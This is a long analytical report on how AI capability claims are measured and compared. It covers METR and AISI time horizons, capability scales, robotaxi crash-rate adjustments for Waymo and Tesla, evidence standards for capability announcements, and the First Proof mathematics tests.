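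*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November 2026. The update added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

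### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

For software tasks, the time a person needs is mostly a good guide to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 systems and compared it with human time. The two rose together over most of the range, but between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people ten times as long were barely harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

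The flat stretch mainly affects estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match METR's straight line. When Nguyen and Fithian calculated each system's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length.

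Human times are also uncertain, partly because of how METR handles failed attempts. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, using only the successful times gives the task a length of three hours, even though half the people didn't finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

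The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every task really took 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, all the horizons would rise by that factor and the rate of growth would stay the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the rate. For example, if METR's strongest professionals tended to get the hardest tasks, METR's time estimates for those tasks would be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

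METR cautions that its task times are for professionals who start with little background knowledge. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might be quicker. It also notes that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much paid work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this last difference is enormous. Naam compared benchmark horizons with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI's performance on work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models on 1 September, he put the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours. By his ratios, the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

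Naam converted the benchmark figures in these comparisons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method. METR didn't measure them, and any error in the conversion carries over into his ratios. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a quarter of a company's tasks were impossible as written, a perfect system would succeed 75% of the time and have no 80% horizon. Even so, gaps this large are strong evidence against applying METR's horizons directly to office work. They don't show that METR's chart is wrong about the tasks it covers, and METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work.

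Human time can also fail as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found little relation between human time and AI success when it tried the method on video understanding, and that another team found the same across a broad range of paid work. Before using a time horizon in a new domain, an evaluator should check that longer tasks are harder for AI.

### The UK's horizon for cyber tasks

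AISI applies the method to short security tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and sets the success rate at 80%. It is unusually careful to say what an estimate means. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes. This means that, in AISI's set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of that length if they resemble the ones AISI used. Quoting only the 16 minutes leaves out the success rate, the token budget and the kind of task, all of which affect the number.

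AISI knew the token budget it chose was too small, because models on its cyber ranges were still improving at 100 million tokens. It argues that a fixed limit makes models from different years comparable. Without a limit, recent models succeed so often on these tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

This reply works if the question is what a model can do with a fixed number of tokens. But AISI also found that recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so the limit may hide some of the progress in addition to lowering every result. METR instead checks whether each model had enough tokens. Horizons from AISI and METR would therefore not be directly comparable even if the tasks were the same.

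In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It acknowledges that some tasks humans do quickly are hard for AI and some that take humans a long time are easy for it, but considers human times more objective than the alternatives.

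### Estimates beyond the hardest tasks

AISI's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time, even with the token limit. When a system never fails, the formula fits its results slightly better with every increase in its assumed ability. The results therefore set no upper limit on the estimate, and are as compatible with a horizon of 2,000 hours as with one of 20. AISI says that Mythos and GPT-5.5 are at the limit of what its tasks can measure.

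METR ran into the same problem. In January 2026 it had more than doubled its number of long tasks, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The following month it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported the estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and wrote that she didn't take the specific number literally. If horizons double every four months, the top of that interval is more than a year of progress ahead of the bottom.

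When the data leave an estimate uncertain, the analyst's choices affect it more. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

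The longer tasks in METR's November update deal with part of the problem, because even the best models fail at some of them. But the human times for these tasks are partly estimates, and checking how long a person takes to do a job that lasts weeks is expensive. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the relation between human time and difficulty could become unusually flat or steep beyond the range they studied, and nobody can tell from the shorter tasks whether it does.

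METR (2026) discussed a different question about extrapolating to months or years in a post on the limits of the method. All the tasks in one of its main sets are self-contained, but most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A model with a three-year horizon on self-contained tasks might still be unable to do the job of someone who spends three years working with others.

Very high reliability is hard to measure for similar reasons. METR calculates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, a perfect system would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be zero. Evaluators therefore can't infer from a model's 50% horizon how long a task it can complete almost every time.

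The same problem occurs with tasks that no system can do. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. That shows the task was beyond all the models tested, but not by how much.

### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

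Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Their conversion formula gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, the same as METR's own estimate, and about three hours for GPT-5, which METR estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes.

A steady gain of 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale is equivalent to multiplying the time horizon by about 7.6 every year. The same progress is linear on the first scale and exponential on the second, so whether it looks exponential depends on the choice of unit as much as on AI.

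Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, considers this a fundamental problem. To say that AI progress is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, we need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks no existing measure of AI capability is such a scale.

He is right about capability in the broad sense, since no one has shown that going from 1.6 to 2.1 adds as much usefulness as going from 2.1 to 2.6. Within item response theory, though, a unit does have a fixed meaning, because on any task with a = 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. A claim about the rate of progress can therefore be accurate about results on a given set of tests but not about AI's effects on the world.

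People are already using such statements to judge how close AI is to speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This comparison assumes that the index's units are equal across the scale. A change of pace is also hard to detect. When Ho and colleagues tested their own method on simulated data with steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time, and they advise combining it with other evidence.

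### Rating what each task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2026 study in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated what each question requires without using information about which models had answered it correctly.

The researchers first wrote rubrics that describe increasing levels of more than a dozen kinds of demand. Some are mental abilities, such as understanding language or searching for information in a text, and others are areas of knowledge. A third group covers how much text is involved, how unusual the question is, and how hard the answer is to guess, all of which can affect difficulty in any subject. The language model GPT-4o then used the rubrics to rate questions from existing benchmarks, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of people.

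The researchers then plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. The resulting profile shows a separate ability for each kind of demand, so a model can be strong in language and weak in some area of knowledge. Finally, they trained a program they call an assessor on the ratings and past results. It uses the ratings of a new question to predict whether a particular model will answer correctly, even if no model has tried that question before.

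The profiles avoid the main weakness of a single number. Other researchers have looked for separate abilities by analysing which benchmark scores rise and fall together across many models, but they disagree on how many there are. Zhou and colleagues cite one study that found three and another that found one. Researchers using these methods must also work out afterwards what each ability is, whereas the rubrics define the abilities in advance.

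Ratings can also show why a benchmark's label is misleading. Zhou and colleagues found that benchmarks often make demands their designers didn't intend. If a reasoning test also requires specialist knowledge, a model may fail it for lack of knowledge. They apply this finding to the long dispute about whether language models can reason, and propose asking how much the models reason instead. They argue that the amount of text and the effect of letting models write out their steps distorted the results of two papers on the subject.

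Because every question is rated on the same scales, an evaluator can build a model's profile from that model's results alone. Two models no longer need to have attempted the same tasks, or to be linked by a third model, to be compared. In principle, an evaluator can also place on these scales a task that only its developer has run.

But the comparison then depends on the ratings. If GPT-4o consistently underrated the difficulty of legal questions, every model tested on law would look less able than it is. Zhou and colleagues tried other language models as raters and compared how well different sets of categories predicted success. They acknowledge that any list of mental abilities reflects the culture of the people who wrote it.

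The ratings don't account for the conditions in which a model attempts a task. The same model may succeed with a large token budget and a good scaffold but fail without them, so each set-up needs its own profile. Predictions also become extrapolations when a task demands more than anything the model has attempted. Finally, outsiders can't rate a task if the developer shows only a film of the result and doesn't publish the instructions, the files or the rule for judging success.

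## How can records from easy and hard operating conditions be compared?

Unlike AI models, which can answer the same test questions, fleets of self-driving cars never drive exactly the same trips. Each company decides where and when its cars operate. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that its makers designed it to handle. A company that keeps its cars on quiet streets in dry weather will have fewer crashes than an equally good rival that operates in a city centre on wet nights.

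Waymo and Tesla both run robotaxi services in the United States, but under different conditions. Waymo publishes crash results for ordinary streets, excluding freeways, in five areas that get little snow. Tesla started in June 2025 in a small part of Austin, Texas. When an ice storm hit the city in January 2026, Tesla shut the service for several days, according to Electrek (2026). That was sensible, but it means Tesla's record leaves out days that are included in the city's crash statistics for human drivers.

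### Why the raw figures mislead

In October 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Tesla had just reported 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week, against 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that this compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average for the spring, and that Waymo was driving about seven times as far nationally. Even a fair count of miles would not measure how well each fleet drove.

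People also compare systems by how far they go between takeovers, when a human driver takes control from the software. Fortune (2025) described a volunteer project that tracks Tesla's supervised driving software, which needs a human ready to step in. The project found about one critical takeover every 340 miles, with city and highway driving combined. The volunteers could probably have raised the distance between takeovers by driving more on highways. Cautious drivers also take over sooner than relaxed ones, which lowers the distance.

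Crash rates are more objective, but they also depend on where the cars drive. In this invented example, the figures in brackets are crashes per million miles:

| | Suburbs | City | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 in 9 million miles (1.0) | 4 in 1 million miles (4.0) | 13 in 10 million miles (1.3) |
| System B | 1 in 2 million miles (0.5) | 24 in 8 million miles (3.0) | 25 in 10 million miles (2.5) |

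System B is safer than System A in both places, but A looks almost twice as safe overall because B does 80% of its driving in the city, where both systems crash more. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The remedy is to calculate what each system's rate would be if both had the same mix of driving:

adjusted rate = (suburban share × suburban rate) + (city share × city rate)

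With equal shares of driving in each setting, A's rate is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.5, and B's is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.75. The shares should match the place the claim is about. In a town where 90% of driving is suburban, A's rate would be 1.3 and B's would be 0.75. B has the lower rate with any mix because its rate is lower in both settings. If each system had the lower rate in one setting, the overall comparison would depend on the mix.

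Dividing the data also weakens the evidence. A's city rate is based on only four crashes. If the two systems were equally safe, chance would give B a lead at least this large about 43% of the time in the suburbs and 38% of the time in the city. The adjustment shows that A's apparent advantage is misleading, but it doesn't prove that B is safer.

A changing mix of driving conditions can also distort one company's record over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of the miles driven by Tesla's supervised software in about a year. If non-highway miles were three times as risky as highway miles, the shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 7%, which is too little to explain a large deterioration.

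Tesla's *Article 39* compares crash rates within each class of road. It reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with the supervised software than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This is a better comparison than a single total, but drivers choose when to switch the software on and can step in when it makes a mistake.

### How Waymo adjusts the human crash rate

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to fit the places where its cars drive. It starts with police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets.

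Waymo then adjusts for crashes that are not reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate accordingly. It doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injury or set off an airbag, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better on those measures.

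The last step uses a method by Chen and colleagues. It works like the example above, but with many small areas of the map instead of just suburbs and city. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of its own miles driven there. If Waymo does 30% of its driving downtown, the downtown rate gets 30% of the weight, even if people do only 5% of their driving there.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These are its results for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault:

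| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent, and crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. The 95% figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

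Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

Waymo doesn't say how much the reweighting changes these results, but it publishes the data for each small area so others can work it out. Location matters because human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's overall rate is 66% below the human rate in Phoenix and 90% below the human rate in San Francisco. The correction for unreported crashes makes less difference, since without it the overall reduction would be about 74%.

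### Objections to Waymo's results

Waymo's results come from its own research, though the methods have been peer-reviewed and anyone can check the crash reports at NHTSA. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

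Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as objecting that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. He is right that the comparison between Waymo and human drivers doesn't match individual trips. The human crash rates are averages for small areas, although Quartz (2026) described the comparison as covering human drivers on identical routes over the same period. Judging by a file name in release notes from Waymo (2025), the human data used that year came from 2022, while the Waymo data ran from September 2020 to June 2025.

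The adjustment also can't account for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so Waymo's results understate its advantage if its cars do more of their driving at those hours than people do, and overstate it if they do less.

The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it uses this rate because it wants to measure how its cars affect current road safety, and because nobody has good data on how far sober, attentive people drive. This is a good answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it is less helpful to a careful driver who wants to know whether a robotaxi would be safer than driving herself.

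Another objection is that Waymo's cars sometimes travel with nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This answer is persuasive, especially because the injury figures also count pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

Waymo would have no advantage in injury crashes only if the human rate were 5.6 times too high. These problems may change the exact percentage, but none seems likely to cause an error that large.

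Analysts cited by Quartz note that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. Reweighting can't predict how the cars would do on other roads, because there is no crash rate to give more weight to. Crash rates also miss some failures. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, note that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger without the car hitting anything.

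### Tesla's record

Tesla's service area in Austin reached 689 square miles in early December, up 56% in less than a month, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), a Chinese news report. People can't order a ride everywhere within that area. In November, EVwire (2026) reported that across six cities Tesla picked passengers up at the door in only 69% of the area it advertised.

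The amount of human help has also changed. At first an employee sat in the front of each car as a monitor, ready to stop it. Motorhead counted 19 Tesla crashes under this arrangement in reports to NHTSA, but an undated Electrek report found no data on how many crashes the monitors had prevented. The crash record from those early miles therefore reflects the software and the monitors together.

Tesla began running cars without monitors in January 2026, but remote operators can still take over. Motorhead found five crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving, three of them since January. In the reports for two of these crashes, Tesla mentioned the remote driver only in the written description. None of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a remote operator driving. Waymo's cars can request information from staff when they meet something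 unusual.

In October Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a Chinese news brief, the cars had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities by 18 October. Tesla reported no injuries and no airbag deployments, whereas it would have expected human drivers to have nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments.

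The claim of no injuries seems to conflict with a crash report to NHTSA. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a Tesla that drove over a pothole in Dallas in September at about 29 miles per hour. A passenger later said they had sought medical care. Waymo counts a crash if anyone alleges an injury, so it would count this one. Tesla may have used a narrower definition.

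Tesla told investors in July that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Motorhead counted three driverless crashes a month from May to July. The crashes may all have been minor, but nobody can check Tesla's claim without a definition of "notable".

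Some of Tesla's critics have made equally poor comparisons. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (February 2026) compared Tesla's 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. But robotaxi companies must report even minor contact that causes damage, while most human crashes that damage only property are never reported to the police.

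The 500,000-mile figure also uses the wrong unit, because it counts a two-car collision once even though two drivers crashed. By the national figures Waymo cites, a police-reported crash happens about every 540,000 miles, but drivers are in one about every 304,000 miles they drive, on average. Correcting this alone would shrink Tesla's apparent disadvantage by almost half.

Outsiders have had trouble making better comparisons because Tesla has withheld information. EVXL found that Tesla had withheld the written descriptions in all its crash reports as confidential, while Waymo and three other companies provided detailed ones. The Dallas report shows that at least some later descriptions are public. According to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, when Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, it didn't say whether that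 included supervised driving.

### Which comparisons the records permit

Waymo's record supports the claim that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary streets in the areas where it operates.

Tesla's record supports a similar but more tentative claim. A fleet as risky as human drivers would be expected to have about nine injury crashes over the same distance, and would have one or none only about once in 800 times. Tesla's fleet had at most one, depending on whether the Dallas crash counts. However, the expected nine is Tesla's own estimate. It works out to 2.9 per million miles, close to Waymo's 3.25 for human drivers in Austin, but the right figure depends on where and when Tesla's cars drove. By October they ran only from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to DoNews.

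The two records can't yet show which company's cars are safer. A fleet with Waymo's overall rate would average about two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, and about one time in eight it would have none. Even if Tesla had no injury crashes, its result would not be surprising for a fleet as safe as Waymo's.

Austin is a good place for a direct comparison, since both companies operate there. Researchers would need each company's driverless miles broken down by small area and time of day, and a single definition of an injury crash for both. They could then compare the two fleets in the areas both serve, giving each area the same weight. They would also have to decide how to treat remote driving. A crash under a remote driver counts against the service as a whole, but if the claim is about the software, each remote takeover should count as a failure whether or not the car crashes.

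### What other AI systems would have to log

Developers could adjust the records of other AI systems in the same way if they kept the right data. For an AI agent that writes software, a suitable log might look like this:

| Robotaxi record | Equivalent for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Miles driven | Every task attempted, including abandoned ones |
| Place and time of day | Programming language, size of the codebase, and how long the task would take a person |
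| Safety monitors and remote drivers | Hints, corrections and approvals from people |
| Software version | Model, scaffold and token budget |
| Crashes by severity | Rejected code, faults found later and outages |
| Days when the service was shut | Tasks that the agent refused or that users kept for themselves |

To compare the agent with programmers, the company would have to record the work of both in the same categories. Both would also need to have done some tasks of each kind. If only people ever work on the payment system, no adjustment can show how the agent would do there.

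The failures and the attempts must also come from the same places and dates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows that this can be hard even for cars. It calculates a rate of 1.67 incidents per million self-driven miles, but warns that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. A database that records only AI failures can't provide a failure rate, because it has no count of attempts.

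A log can also divide tasks into so many categories that most contain too few to be useful. The developer should therefore choose the few features that affect success most. Task difficulty should usually be one of them, because people may give an agent harder work as they come to trust it, and its overall success rate can then fall even while it improves at every kind of task.

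## What evidence should count for which claim?

A company that reports how often its coding agent succeeds needs a log of every task the agent attempted, whereas a claim that a model has proved one theorem needs only the proof and an honest account of where it came from. The following table gives a reasonable minimum of evidence for the four kinds of claim developers make most often.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
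|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "Our model proved an open conjecture" | A result that outsiders have verified, and an account of all the help that people and software gave | A proof that nobody outside the company has checked |
| Reliability | "Our agent fixes 80% of reported bugs" | The results of all attempts on a stated sample of tasks, with the budget for each | A count of successes without a count of attempts |
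| Generality | "Our robot can tidy any kitchen" | The success rate on unseen tasks that someone else chose | A high score in the developer's own kitchen |
| Matching humans | "Our model diagnoses as well as doctors do" | A comparison in which people have their usual tools, enough time and a reason to try | A score from doctors without their reference books |

Many announcements combine several of these claims. For example, "Our robot tidies kitchens as well as a professional cleaner" needs the evidence in the last three rows.

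Five safeguards each take a choice away from whoever stages the demonstration. Fixing the criteria in advance stops a developer from deciding what counts as success after seeing the results. Letting outsiders choose the tasks stops the developer from picking ones its system does well. If outsiders also run the system, nobody from the company can give it a hint halfway through or quietly start again after a bad run. Published logs and failures show how many attempts were made and who did which part of the work. Publishing the cost mainly helps users, who can judge whether they could afford the same result. The other four safeguards make a success stronger evidence of the claimed ability because they close off ways to succeed without it.

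### First Proof

First Proof tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so the systems can't have seen the answers. Its organisers held three rounds in 2026 and tightened the rules after the first.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Human help | Nobody checked | None | None |
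| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees per answer | The same, with negative marks for wrong answers |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| OpenAI's public model alone | No formal grade | 4 or 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil, a scaffold | No formal grade | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the first round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten questions from their own research and let anyone work on them for a week. Google and OpenAI solved eight at least partly, while the public solved three, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Better models or scaffolds may explain the gap, but so may help from mathematicians. Google's team said there had been "absolutely no human intervention". OpenAI acknowledged that people had selected the best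 of a few attempts on some problems, and called its process "not as clean as we would like".

Selecting an answer is a form of help. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and a mathematician picks the best of three attempts, the success rate can rise to 78%. The mathematician has also had to tell right proofs from wrong ones.

The newsletter that carried *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a response by Kolda, one of the organisers, described human input as "strictly against the rules". But the organisers hadn't enforced any rules. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that they found some answers nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI. The first round therefore produced good evidence for existence claims where a proof held up, but poor evidence about what AI could do alone.

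The organisers ran the whole second round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Each of four systems received the ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to answer, with no further contact. The organisers accepted only publicly available models and turned down offers to test companies' internal ones. They gave the answers animal names so that the referees didn't know which system had written which. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections so routine that the referee wouldn't need to see them.

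The people who contributed the problems also wrote down in advance how hard each one was and what a solution would show. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years before he proved it. He wrote that an AI would have to find its own proof or translate the one in his earlier paper, and that a good graduate student who knew the paper could do the translation fairly quickly. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof, and two never cited him. Because Schwartz had written his statement first, nobody could present this as an independent solution to a 50-year-old problem.

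The best-documented comparison is between GPT-5.5 Pro alone and ProofCouncil, a scaffold that an academic team built mainly around the same model. *ProofCouncil* (2026) counts six passes for the scaffold, at about $350 per problem, and four for the model alone, at about $12. That paper analyses only nine of the ten problems, and First Proof's later comparison implies one more pass for each system. Without the costs, a reader might credit the scaffold's better score entirely to its design.

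Nature reported that the AI models "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". The test couldn't show this, because it included only problems that mathematicians had already solved, so their score was perfect by design. Those mathematicians had also spent between a few hours and several months on each problem. A fair comparison would have given other mathematicians the same ten problems and a time limit.

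The organisers had also made the test somewhat harder by trying the candidate problems on several models in April and then dropping two of the problems. None of the models solved any of the final ten within the 30 minutes allowed. The scores may therefore understate how often AI would solve a typical unpublished problem with a short proof.

In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems. Every problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888 in total, and GPT-6 Astra, tested without a scaffold, solved seven for $36. A system based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none and cost about $2,000. The referees judged that four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

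*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which wrong answers lost marks. Referees scored each answer from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right. On this very small sample, Siege's answers were no more dependable than GPT-6 Astra's, even though Siege had chosen which problems to answer.

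First Proof described the October scores as an improvement on June, but this is uncertain because both the problems and the scoring had changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out these changes and advises against combining the two rounds into one success rate. Ten problems are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample, nine successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55% to almost 100%, and seven with 35% to 93%. The proofs do establish what these systems achieved without human help, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) links to the logs, code and referee reports so that anyone can check.

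Problems of this kind stop being a fair test once their answers are public. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* assessed its own scaffold on the October set after that point, using a second language model to compare the results with the published answers. The paper acknowledges that these grades are not reviews of the proofs. A score obtained this way shouldn't go in the same column as the referees' scores.

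Adamczewski and Bloom concede that their fixed list of open Erdős problems can't show how much of a solution was already published. First Proof's unpublished problems make this easier to judge, though Schwartz's case shows that a closely related answer may still be available. Neither set is a random sample of mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead samples conjectures at random from recent papers, which is the right approach for a claim about how often AI can settle the questions mathematicians ordinarily ask.

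OpenAI's mass release of 372 results in October 2026 disclosed much less about human help. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but only ten came with the prompts. A Lean proof doesn't show whether a mathematician suggested the key idea.

### Guidance for evaluators

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*. It advises outside evaluators on tests that software can mark. Evaluators should first write down why they are running the test, exactly what ability they want to measure, and what they are leaving out. They should run each question several times, report the uncertainty, and keep full logs along with the model version and settings. The glossary defines preregistration as agreeing on the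 method and goals before collecting any data, and calls it best practice.

The most specific advice is about elicitation. An evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt until its score improves on a set of questions may end up with a prompt that suits only those questions. The network recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the final questions "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

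Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. With 100 questions, only about 25 remain for the final score, and a model that gets 20 of those right could have a true success rate anywhere from 59% to 93%. The network acknowledges that the number of questions matters more than the percentages used to split them, so an evaluator with thousands of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

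The guidance leaves out tests of agents, open-world evaluations, and the interpretation of results. It will help an evaluator produce a trustworthy score, but it doesn't cover what a company may conclude from that score in an announcement.

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every score depends on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. An average treats all questions as equally informative, whereas item response theory gives more credit for hard ones. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks. One model was as accurate at a word task as at recognising sarcasm, but item response theory rated its ability higher on the word task because those questions were harder.

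The choice of theory also changed what the models seemed to be bad at. The models did poorly at recommending films, and one analysis could attribute this only to weak social reasoning. A second analysis could also attribute it to missing knowledge of the world, and it gave the same models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators fill in an Evaluation Card with four parts:

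1. What a higher score is supposed to mean.
2. Which skills the tasks require, and whether they form a structure.
3. Which conditions, such as wording or token budget, the evaluator varied and which stayed fixed.
4. Whether the conclusion survives under another plausible theory.

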